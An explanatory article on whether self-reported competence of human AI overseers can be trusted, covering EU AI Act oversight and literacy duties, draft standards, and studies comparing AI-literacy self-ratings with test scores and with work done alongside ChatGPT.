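# Can the self-reported competence of human AI overseers be trusted?

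## Who oversees AI and what proof of competence is asked of them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and can correct or stop it, or that they decide beforehand whether an organisation may use it. Companies, public authorities and lawmakers rely on it as a safeguard in lending, hiring, medicine and other fields where a wrong output can seriously harm someone. Oversight works only if the overseers are competent, and organisations often know little about their skill beyond what the overseers themselves report, such as an answer on a form, a signature or a record of a course. Psychologists have long studied how well such reports match measured ability. The question matters more in practice now because European Union (EU) law includes a duty to appoint competent overseers.

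In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a savings bank starts using a newly released AI system to score loan applications in early 2028. EU law treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the bank must assign someone to oversee the system. It picks a loan officer with twelve years' experience, who states that she understands the system and would feel confident overruling it. She also has a certificate from a commercial online course such as Copilot Academy's *AI literacy course*, which has fifty minutes of lessons on how AI works, the EU's risk levels and how to spot invented facts, followed by a ten-minute exam of 16 questions. The pass mark is 80%, or 13 right answers. The course is for anyone who uses an AI tool at work, and its syllabus has no lesson on credit scoring or the bank's system. The bank has to judge whether she is fit for the role from her statement and that certificate.

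### The overseer and the approver

The loan officer is an overseer, a person who watches an AI system's outputs or actions while it is in use and can correct or stop it. Someone else at the bank, perhaps the head of credit risk, approved the system for certain kinds of loan up to a set amount. That person is an approver, who decides whether an organisation may deploy an AI system and under what conditions.

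The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, makes a similar distinction between oversight before deployment and oversight in real time in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). It considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential, because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. That ranking is open to doubt, because a real-time overseer who misses an error harms one applicant, while an approver who misreads a test report before deployment may let the same error through for all applicants.

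The two jobs call for different abilities. An overseer has to pick out a few wrong outputs among many right ones, at working speed, with the system's answer already on the screen. She needs to know what information the system lacks, such as that the applicant started a job last week. She also has to leave sound outputs alone, since an officer who overturned every refusal would catch all the wrongful ones but also reverse the correct ones. Finally, she needs the authority to have her decision carried out. The Supervisor's definition of an operator includes both this authority and proper training.

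The person who approves an AI system for a bank may never look at a single loan application. They review test results, error rates for different groups of applicants, the supplier's documentation and a plan for monitoring. They must judge whether that evidence covers the bank's intended use, notice what nobody tested, and be willing to refuse approval or attach conditions. Twelve years of reading loan files is decent preparation for overseeing the system but rather poor preparation for approving it. In a small firm, one person may hold both roles and must then show competence in each. An approver's signed statement that they have understood the risks is not enough on its own to show competence, because it is also a self-report.

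### Terms for judging competence

A *self-rating* is a person's own judgment of their knowledge, skill or performance, such as the loan officer's rating of 8 out of 10 for her understanding of the scoring system. A *performance test* scores what a person answers or does against a known right answer or an agreed standard. For example, the bank could give her forty scored applications, including six in which the examiner has planted a fault, and count how many of the six she finds and how many sound applications she wrongly flags.

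*Correlation*, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two measures rise and fall together; 0 means no linear relation. Suppose five loan officers rate themselves 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and then score 12, 9, 14, 10 and 15 on a test with 20 questions. To get *r*, multiply each officer's distance from the average rating by the same officer's distance from the average score, and add up the products, which gives 7. Then divide by the square root of the two sums of squared distances multiplied together:

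*r* = 7 / √(10 × 26) ≈ 0.43

Ratings and scores are only loosely related here (*r* = 0.43). A bank that appointed the two most confident officers would get the best scorer and the second worst. The correlation also doesn't measure errors that everyone shares, since *r* would still be 0.43 if all five had rated themselves two points higher. For AI knowledge in particular, researchers have found only weak agreement between what people claim to know and how they score.

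*Reliability* is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Short tests tend to be less reliable. If the course exam draws its 16 questions at random from a large bank, a candidate who knows the answers to 75% of the bank has about a 40% chance of getting the 13 right answers needed to pass. A candidate who knows 85% has about a 21% chance of failing. So a pass does not separate these two candidates very well, even on the general knowledge the exam covers.

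*Metacognition* is a person's monitoring and judgment of their own thinking and performance. The loan officer uses it when she realises that she cannot follow a self-employed applicant's accounts and calls a colleague. One measurable part of metacognition is *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual success. If she marks fifty of her decisions as "80% sure" and forty turn out right, she is well calibrated at that level; if only thirty do, she is overconfident. A well-calibrated person can still be unskilled. An officer who is 50% sure of every decision and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but a bank should not rely on her loan decisions, though it might value her candour about when she needs help.

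*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a system recommends refusing an application because it has misread a monthly salary as an annual one. The officer confirms the refusal, although the payslip is in the file and she would have seen the mistake at once if she had started with it. A person can explain automation bias well in an exam and still do this when busy.

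### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It places heavy duties on high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, education, migration control and access to essential services such as credit. The duties are divided between the provider, broadly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a bank. The European Commission confirmed in draft guidelines that placing a person in the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class (summarised in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026).

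Two articles deal with the overseer. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also supply it in such a way that the overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance;
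- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Because overseers need only be "enabled", a provider could plausibly meet this duty by giving a bank clear documentation, a readable screen and a working stop button, even if the bank's overseer understands none of it. Article 14 requires only awareness of automation bias, which is much less than the ability to resist it. It is stricter for one use, remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate.

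The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It lists competence and training separately, which suggests that completing a course was not meant to be enough to establish competence. But the article contains no test, pass mark, qualification or document by which a deployer could prove competence, and its third paragraph preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The rule on records is easier to check, since it requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs might eventually provide evidence about the overseer too, if they record what she did with each output.

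Other duties depend on the overseer's competence. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, but it can do this only if someone notices the problem.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has explained who this competent person is or how to enforce the requirement, and says that for many companies it is usually someone they already had. The complaint about enforcement is slightly overstated, since the Act obliges member states to set penalties for infringements. But it is not yet clear what an inspector should accept as proof of competence. In May 2026, the Commission's draft guidelines covered only which systems count as high-risk, with guidance on compliance to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

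### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 of the Act applies to providers and deployers of AI systems generally, not only those covered by the high-risk rules. It concerns their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to make informed use of AI. From 2 February 2025, these organisations had to do their best to give staff a "sufficient level" of literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff, taking account of people's knowledge and experience and the context of use, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

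The lawmakers' reasons, given in the recitals, are the burden on smaller firms and the view that one strict obligation would not suit every kind of organisation. The outcome was a compromise. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission had proposed removing the direct duty on organisations, and the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in the form of "support".

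Even the older, stricter wording of Article 4 did not require organisations to measure employees' knowledge, according to the European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* quotes the Commission's advice that organisations need no certificate and can keep an internal record of training. The bank's certificate therefore exceeds what Article 4 requires.

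The Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, so the person overseeing a high-risk system must still have the "necessary competence". The AI literacy duty does not guarantee any particular level of literacy for anyone, so a training record can fully satisfy it but fall well short of meeting the oversight duty. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) sets a competence requirement for the person who authorises deployment. The closest the Omnibus comes is a recital that describes AI literacy as equipping people to make informed decisions about deploying AI systems.

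The Omnibus also delayed the duties on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in products that come under the EU safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market before its date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, and so are later units of the same type and model. However, public authorities must bring the systems intended for their use into line by 2 August 2030. The bank in the example has to name a competent overseer because its system is new, but a competitor that runs an unchanged model from 2026 may have no such duty.

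By 2 August 2027, the Commission is to specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. In those cases, it may limit how several articles of the AI Act apply, including Article 14. AI in machinery moves largely under the EU's separate machinery law. The AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over into that law include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the explicit requirement for a competent person could disappear for AI in machinery unless other rules supply it.

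Rules outside the EU tend to be looser. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) says that four other countries (Argentina, Bahrain, South Africa and Uganda) already require a human role in automated decisions, though their rules are less specific than the EU's. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework calls for staff to receive risk training relevant to their duties, according to Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026).

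### From checklist to empirical test

Technical standards could fill the gap that the legislation leaves, but the two most relevant ones are unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance to organisations of every type. It became a draft international standard in November 2025, and the German standards institute took public comments on it until 16 February 2026. The British catalogue entry, BSI's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is for the same draft.

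A European standard is at a similar stage. The third part of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, prEN 18229-3, will contain requirements and guidance on human oversight. BSI, the British standards body, issued its draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 30 July 2026. The standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may be less useful to a bank assessing whether its loan officer is competent than to the supplier of the bank's scoring system.

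In a position paper that reports no experiment, Langer and colleagues expect proof of compliance to fall somewhere on a range. At one end is a checklist for an internal or external auditor. Their sample items include whether the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust" AI outputs, whether she has received adequate training in the system's capacities and limitations, and whether there is a stop button. Apart from the stop button, these items record what the organisation did for the overseer. The savings bank could tick the overtrust item by citing the online course. The training item should be harder to satisfy, because the course did not cover the bank's system, but an auditor who reads "adequate" generously could accept the course for that item too.

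An empirical test is at the other end of the range. Overseers monitor the system for a set time, and the examiner records whether they detect erroneous or problematic outputs, intervene when they should and correctly override bad decisions. Langer and colleagues also have in mind experiments that compare oversight designs, such as different ways of explaining an output, to find which helps people most. Much of the expense the researchers warn of comes from these experiments, which need many participants and a research team. Testing one loan officer on the bank's own system is a smaller undertaking. But if she misses the faults, the bank can't tell from the score alone whether the cause is her, a cluttered screen or a workload that nobody could manage.

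Interface's proposal falls between the least and most demanding requirements, and sorts staff into three tiers. For general staff, a record of awareness training is enough. For people whose jobs require them to use AI, it recommends training records for the specific system and a written rationale. For those who operate or oversee high-risk systems, it recommends a documented competence assessment, reviewed at least once a year or when the system changes. The brief notes that completion records can show that training took place, while an assessment can provide evidence of whether understanding improved. Interface advises against certification for now, citing a 2024 review of AI literacy scales. The review found that the validated scales had been built for students and the general public, and that few had been tested beyond basic validity. An employer who wants to assess a credit-scoring overseer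 therefore cannot simply buy a proven test, and a scale of general AI knowledge would in any case be weak evidence of whether she would notice that the system had misread a payslip.

Some of the difficulties that Langer and colleagues raise apply to any method of testing overseers. Some faults have no agreed right answer. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so an examiner who plants an "unfair" refusal must first choose a definition and defend it. This objection is serious for discrimination but much less so for a salary in the wrong column, where the right answer is in the file. Understanding and automation bias are psychological states, so an examiner can only infer them from behaviour. An overseer of a self-driving car needs sustained vigilance, whereas one in hiring or lending may need training in ethical reasoning, so a good result in one setting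 may not transfer to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat a test, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one.

The paper warns just as sharply against having no standard. Without concrete, testable criteria, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation under audit can justify in hindsight whatever it did. Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with an empirical test, which is run if the checklist result is unclear. At the bank, this could mean that the loan officer's checklist has every box ticked and nobody tests whether she can catch a bad decision.

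## How far self-ratings of AI knowledge agree with test scores

The loan officer's rating of 8 out of 10 would help the bank if people who rate their AI knowledge highly also tend to know more. Researchers can check this by giving the same people a self-rating scale and a test, then correlating the two scores. Few have done so, partly because tests were scarce until recently. In *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (2024), Lintner counted 13 self-report scales and only three performance-based ones. Several new tests have appeared since, and nearly all reported correlations lie between 0 and 0.25.

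### What the scales and the tests ask

The Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS) has 34 statements about a person's abilities with AI, each rated from 0 to 10. Koch and Carolus (2024) give a ten-statement short form in *Meta-Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale*. It includes "I can assess what advantages and disadvantages the use of an artificial intelligence entails" and a statement that comes close to an overseer's job, "I can prevent an AI from influencing me in my decisions." A 0 means the ability is hardly there, and a 10 means it is almost perfect. The instructions don't describe a 5 or an 8, so two people with the same knowledge can choose different numbers. For example, a loan officer who compares herself with colleagues who avoid AI might choose 8, while a programmer who compares himself with the people who build the models might choose 5.

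Other scales work similarly. The Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale (AILS) has 12 statements about awareness, use, evaluation and ethics, which people rate from 1 to 7, according to *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing*. One statement is about whether they can evaluate what an AI product can and cannot do after using it for a while. SNAIL, a scale for non-experts in AI, has 31 items on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application.

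In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) developed a performance test of 20 multiple-choice questions on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In one question, an AI tool has summarised a research paper as finding that children with more screen time have shorter attention spans, and the candidate must choose what to do next. The right answer is to check the summary against the paper; the wrong ones are to accept it, ask the same tool for more details, or get a second summary from another AI tool.

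The AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS) has 51 multiple-choice questions and covers AI more broadly. One question in *Items in the AICOS Long Version* is about the central risks of using AI to predict crime, and the correct answer is discrimination against suspects because of their origin and status.

Some of the answers marked correct are open to dispute. In one AICOS question, the correct way to find out whether an online assistant is a person or an AI is to make an ironic remark, because people understand irony better. That was sounder advice a few years ago than it is now. Another question describes a model that recognises dogs almost perfectly in its training pictures but fails on a new one. According to the answer key, the model may be fitted too closely to those pictures, so nobody should add more data. A machine-learning engineer could reasonably object, since more varied data is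 a standard remedy for that problem. An expert who rightly rates herself highly can lose points on such questions, but they would have to be very common to hide a strong correlation between self-ratings and test scores.

### Three correlations from one research programme

The most direct summary of the evidence is an exploratory meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of several studies, which Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, published in September 2026. It combines three correlations between a total self-rating and a total test score:

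- Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024), in *Meta AI literacy scale*, gave 120 German-speaking adults MAILS and a test of 30 questions by another team. The correlation was 0.21.
- Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, gave 514 adults in Germany the short MAILS and AICOS. The correlation was 0.04.
- The same three researchers published a 12-question version of the test, AICOS-S, in 2026. In a study of 2,131 German-speaking adults, its correlation with the short MAILS was 0.05.

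To pool them, Verí first converts each correlation to a value *z*, the inverse hyperbolic tangent of *r*, because the sampling error of *z* depends almost entirely on the number of people. Each study's weight is then the number of people minus three. The model can also allow for real differences between studies, but here it estimated those differences at about zero, so sample size alone decides the weights:

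*z* = (117 × 0.213 + 511 × 0.040 + 2128 × 0.050) / 2756 ≈ 0.055

Converting this back gives a pooled correlation of *r* = 0.055 across 2,765 people. Self-ratings and test scores therefore share about 0.3% of their variation (*r*² ≈ 0.003).

The 95% interval for the average correlation runs from −0.047 to 0.156. It is wide despite the large number of people because the Hartung-Knapp method allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread between studies from only three of them. A conventional interval would run from 0.018 to 0.092, so whether the average correlation is distinguishable from zero depends on the method. This hardly matters for the bank, because even a correlation of 0.156 would leave almost 98% of the variation in test scores unexplained.

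A more serious problem is that the three results are less independent than results from three separate teams would be, because they come from one research programme and all use a version of MAILS. If MAILS is an unusually poor self-rating scale, or if this group's recruitment attracts unusual participants, the pooled figure has the same fault. It also can't show how well self-ratings on SNAIL or AILS would agree with test scores.

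The AICOS-S study also accounts for 77.2% of the weight in the pooled estimate. Without it, the pooled correlation is 0.107, with an interval from −0.747 to 0.828, which is too wide to rule out a strong correlation in either direction. Leaving out one of the other two studies instead gives 0.048 or 0.106, depending on which is removed. The estimate therefore stays low whichever study is left out, but most of its apparent precision comes from the AICOS-S sample.

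That study contains an unexplained discrepancy. Its paper reports *r* = 0.05 with a *p*-value of 0.11, meaning that a correlation at least that far from zero would turn up by chance 11% of the time if there were no relation. With 2,131 people, the *p*-value should be about 0.021. Perhaps only some of them filled in MAILS, since about 1,000 people would give the reported *p*-value. If so, the study should get about half its present weight, and the same calculation gives a pooled correlation of about 0.06. An error in the correlation itself would matter more, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Verí kept the reported correlation and the full sample size, and disclosed the problem.

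Verí also found other candidate studies, including one of professionals, but did not finish extracting their numbers, so the pool omits them. Some of the remaining evidence may add little. For example, in a small comparison in *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), students answered six questions about their own AI literacy and five test questions. The correlation between their self-ratings and test scores was −0.39, so those who rated themselves higher tended to score lower. But the *p*-value of about 0.21 implies only about a dozen students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.2.

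Among the German-speaking adults in the meta-analysis, people's self-ratings gave almost no information about how they would rank on a knowledge test, so neither score is a substitute for the other. The correlation may be different for people in general or for overseers, whom none of the studies sampled as a group. A correlation also cannot show whether people overrate themselves. Verí proposes a workplace assessment with several separate parts but has not tested it.

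### Teachers in Taiwan

*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) later compared self-ratings with test scores among practising and trainee school teachers in Taiwan, using a different scale. Of those surveyed in February 2025, 288 completed both the scale and the test. The researchers built both on the same framework, to cover concepts, use, evaluation and ethics. On the scale, teachers rated statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices" from 1 to 5. The test set its questions in classroom situations. In one, teachers had to pick the task that suited a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming new character designs for a video game.

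The researchers did not report a correlation between total scores. After dropping items that worked badly, they correlated four self-ratings with three parts of the test:

| Self-rating | Test: concepts | Test: evaluating what AI can do | Test: practical and ethical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ethics | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Evaluation | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Use | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

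Self-ratings and test scores are related, but only weakly, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that they "are not correlated". With 288 people, a correlation above about 0.12 is statistically significant by the usual threshold, and seven of the twelve correlations are, before any correction for multiple tests. When Verí added the average of the twelve, 0.146, to the three German results, the pooled correlation rose to 0.079, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.181. That average includes pairs in which the self-rating and the test cover different topics, as well as pairs in which they cover the same one, so it is only roughly comparable to correlations between total scores.

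A statistical method that finds similar patterns of scores also divided the teachers into six groups. One group of 43 rated themselves high but scored lower on the test. Another group of 59 rated themselves low, although their test scores were close to average. A group of 40 had fairly high scores on both, and 99 teachers in two groups were near the average on both. The last 47 did well on the test but gave themselves average ratings. The clear underestimators outnumbered the clear overestimators, so an employer who assumed that inaccurate self-ratings are always too high would misjudge this sample.

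However, "overestimation" here is relative. The researchers standardised all the scores before forming the groups, so an overestimator is a teacher whose self-rating ranks higher among her colleagues than her test score does, and she can be one even if she rated herself quite modestly. Any two weakly related measures will also produce some people who are high on one and low on the other, so the groups usefully illustrate the weak correlations in the table but don't explain them.

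The bank's loan officer has taken an AI course, so it would be useful to know whether such training improves self-assessment, but the paper is unclear on this. Its results section reports overestimation only among teachers who had already learned about AI, in a group of 75 out of 186. The discussion section describes experienced teachers' overestimation as "milder" than that of inexperienced teachers, although the results list no overestimating group among the inexperienced. The teachers also weren't randomly assigned to training, so even a clear difference could reflect who chose to take a course.

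### Whether a scale and a test measure the same thing

Low correlations may not count against self-ratings, because the scale and the test measure different things. The short MAILS includes statements about designing AI applications and coping with frustration, which a knowledge test doesn't cover. Markus and colleagues, who developed AICOS, also expected little agreement. They predicted a correlation with self-ratings of no more than 0.20 and found 0.04. They count this as evidence that their test is valid, since they take it to show that perceived and actual knowledge are separate.

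A year earlier, Koch and colleagues, a team that shares two members with the AICOS team, had made the opposite prediction, that MAILS would correlate highly with a knowledge test if it measured AI literacy. They found a correlation of 0.21 and also counted that as confirmation. The two teams treat almost any small positive correlation as support for the instrument they are validating.

Self-ratings correlate only a little better with test scores when both cover the same content, which suggests that different content isn't the main reason for the low correlations. In the German sample of 120 people, self-rated knowledge and understanding of AI correlated at 0.25 with the knowledge test, compared with 0.02 for self-rated ability to create AI. Among the Taiwanese teachers, self-rated grasp of concepts had its highest correlation, 0.24, with the test of concepts. But self-rated evaluation correlated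 at only 0.10 with the test of evaluation, lower than its correlation with the test of concepts. The highest correlation in the German sample, 0.41, was between the knowledge test and people's ratings of how well they control their emotions when using AI. Koch and colleagues suggest that emotional control helps people learn. The correlation may also be partly due to chance, since it is the highest of a dozen from 120 people.

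Noise in the measures explains little of the gap. A correlation between two imperfect measures understates the correlation between the things they measure, and dividing it by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together gives an estimate without the noise. The reliability estimates are 0.83 for AICOS and 0.77 for the short MAILS, so the correlation of 0.04 becomes:

0.04 / √(0.83 × 0.77) ≈ 0.05

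Even the best result from Taiwan would rise only to about 0.35 if one assumes the least reliable part of the test.

The self-rating scales seem to measure something consistently. When Koch and colleagues gave MAILS and three other self-rating scales to 149 adults, nearly all in the United Kingdom, the total MAILS score for AI literacy correlated with the parts of the other scales at between 0.42 and 0.93. Tests also agree with each other, as AICOS correlated at 0.58 with questions from two older tests. MAILS scores appear to be closely related to liking and using AI. In the British sample, the total score correlated at 0.55 with a positive attitude towards AI. In the German sample of 120, it correlated at 0.49 with how often people said they used AI and at only 0.21 with what they knew about it. Part of that difference may arise because people also reported their own use, and someone who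 chooses high numbers on one questionnaire may do so on the next.

The defender is therefore partly right, but if a high self-rating mostly shows that the loan officer likes AI and uses it often, it is poor evidence that she understands the scoring system, though it may help the bank plan her training. The tests are also limited. AICOS measures knowledge, which often has only a weak relation to behaviour, as Markus and colleagues acknowledge. An officer could fail a question about machine learning and still notice a misread payslip. A low correlation between self-ratings and quiz scores therefore doesn't prove that self-ratings are equally unrelated to how officers do their work. Testing that requires studies in which people do something with an AI system.

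### Predicting work with a chatbot

Jin and colleagues studied 83 students from medical, healthcare and nursing courses. The students took GLAT and a short chart-reading test, and rated their own skill with ChatGPT. They then studied three charts of how nurses had worked together in a simulated ward, wrote a short response and answered six questions. Afterwards they repeated the task with new data and help from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

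The researchers used a regression, which estimates how strongly each measure predicts the score on the chatbot task when the other measures stay the same. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the task (*p* = 0.040). Students who rated themselves one standard deviation higher scored 0.159 standard deviations lower, although this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.118). The two estimates differ by about two and a half standard errors if they are roughly independent, so GLAT probably predicts performance better than the self-rating, at least for this task.

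This is a small advantage to rely on, however. Chart reading was a stronger predictor than GLAT, at 0.322, which fits the common-sense view that people need to understand the material before they can use an AI's help with it. This would suggest that the bank should test the loan officer on loan files as well as on AI. All the measures together accounted for about 32% of the variation in scores, and a student's score without the chatbot barely predicted the score with it. The chatbot may have changed who did well, or six questions may have been too few to measure skill accurately.

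In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) observed 116 French pupils, most aged 13 to 15, as they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt to type into the chatbot. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils. For each problem, the researchers recorded whether the pupil used the prompt or rewrote it, whether they judged the chatbot's reply correctly, and whether they asked a follow-up question.

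Beforehand, the pupils filled in one questionnaire about generative AI and another about how they monitor their own thinking. Neither was related to their final scores (correlations of 0.01 and 0.04), and neither reliably predicted their behaviour with the chatbot. Pupils who were better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones tended to score higher.

Most of the pupils had also attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. They accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% among pupils who had not attended. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. Their answers to the questionnaire about AI hardly changed, so a school that judged the workshop by that questionnaire might have concluded that the pupils had learned almost nothing. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop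 by timetable, so some of the difference between the groups may have existed before the workshop.

The study is weaker evidence against self-ratings of skill than it might seem. Much of the AI questionnaire was about attitudes, trust and how useful pupils found ChatGPT, and nobody had validated the questionnaire for this age group. The other questionnaire was about thinking in general. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, which used the same kind of science problems, did find that pupils who reported monitoring their thinking more closely behaved more carefully with the chatbot. Teenagers doing ungraded exercises are also in a very different position from a loan officer whose decisions affect other people's finances.

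### Self-assessment in other fields

Self-ratings of other skills have been studied for much longer, and they generally agree better with performance. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of how people's views of their own ability relate to their performance in areas including academic work, languages, medicine, sport and jobs. The average correlation was 0.29, and the individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63. Verí's pooled figure of 0.055 is below that range, although its interval extends well into it.

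An average correlation of 0.29 is modest, since self-ratings at that level share about 8% of their variation with performance. Professional training doesn't guarantee closer agreement. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' self-assessments with an external measure. Of the 20 comparisons, 13 showed little or no relation, or an inverse one, and seven showed a positive relation. In several studies, the least skilled doctors and the most confident doctors assessed themselves least accurately. Doctors have years of supervised practice and regular examinations, much more than most people who oversee AI have.

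Zell and Krizan also found that self-ratings agreed more closely with performance when they concerned a specific ability rather than a broad one, when the task was familiar or fairly simple, and when researchers measured performance objectively. Most statements on the AI scales, however, are broad, such as whether someone can use AI "meaningfully" to achieve their goals, and the technology is new to many people and keeps changing. People also often get no feedback on how well they use AI. Someone who accepts a false answer from a chatbot may never find out, whereas someone who speaks bad French soon notices that nobody understands. These differences may explain why the correlations for AI are lower than in most other fields, though nobody has tested this directly.

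Some newer scales with more specific statements have had more encouraging results. Verí describes a 13-item scale of critical thinking in AI use, which Lau and colleagues developed in six studies with 1,341 people. It covers how people verify AI answers and reflect on them. In a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool, people who scored higher used more ways of checking and judged more accurately whether claims were true. *AI literacy for self-regulated learning among pre-service teachers* reports that trainee teachers' self-ratings were positively associated with their scores on a test of judgment covering the same topics. People may know more about their habits than about their level of ability. The loan officer may not know whether her understanding of the scoring system deserves a 6 or an 8, but she probably knows whether she usually opens the payslip before she looks at the score. However,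 she also knows which answer the bank would prefer and may be tempted to give it, a temptation that anonymous volunteers in a study don't face.

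## How well people judge their own work when AI helps them

A rating such as 8 out of 10 is vague, so a bank could ask about a particular piece of work instead. After the loan officer handles twenty applications with the scoring system's help, she can say how many she thinks she got right and which ones she doubts. Researchers have asked similar questions of people working with chatbots and coding assistants. These workers' answers match their actual performance somewhat better than general self-ratings of AI knowledge do, but they are often far too favourable.

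### Two errors of self-judgment

People can misjudge their own work in two ways. They may have a general tendency to rate themselves too high or too low, or they may fail to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose the loan officer and a colleague each decide twenty applications, each get 14 right, and state how sure they are of every decision:

| | The 14 right decisions | The 6 wrong decisions | Average confidence |
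|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | 95% sure of each | 85% sure of each | 92% |
| Colleague | 80% sure of seven, 60% sure of seven | 80% sure of three, 60% sure of three | 70% |

The loan officer makes only the first error. She is right 70% of the time and feels 92% sure on average, but she felt less sure of every decision she got wrong than of those she got right. If the bank tells her to recheck anything she rates below 90%, she will reopen exactly the six files she got wrong. Her colleague makes only the second error. His average confidence matches his success rate, but if he rechecks the ten decisions he is least sure of, he will find three of his six mistakes, about as many as he would find by picking ten files at random. The second error is arguably worse in an overseer, because a manager can allow for consistent exaggeration but can't recover information that the confidence ratings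 never contained.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), a paper on language models, borrows two ideas from psychology, which it calls calibration and sensitivity. It also warns that sensitivity depends heavily on how well someone can do the task, so a difference in skill can look like a difference in self-knowledge.

A common measure of sensitivity is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person was more confident in one of their right answers, chosen at random, than in a random one of their wrong answers. Ties count as half. The loan officer's AUC is 1 and her colleague's is 0.5, the value for guessing.

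### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors. In its first study, 246 adults in the United States solved 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT appeared beside each problem, with a button for copying the problem into the chat. People had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem, with no upper limit. After each answer they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had solved.

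ChatGPT users solved 12.98 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.50. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who worked on the same problems without AI averaged 9.45. Fernandes and colleagues round these differences to a gain of three points and an overestimate of four, but both are about 3.5. ChatGPT by itself averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly more than its users did, although 55% of users beat that figure.

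People's slider ratings only weakly separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Their average confidence was 82.5 out of 100 when they were right and 77.0 when they were wrong, and the average AUC was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For 36 of the 246 people, the ratings did no better than chance.

Perhaps these volunteers simply had no reason to think hard about their scores. In the second study, the researchers promised extra money to people whose estimates came close to their real scores. They also added a group who worked without AI, which the first study had lacked. After exclusions, 452 people remained:

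| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Estimated score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence when right | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence when wrong | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

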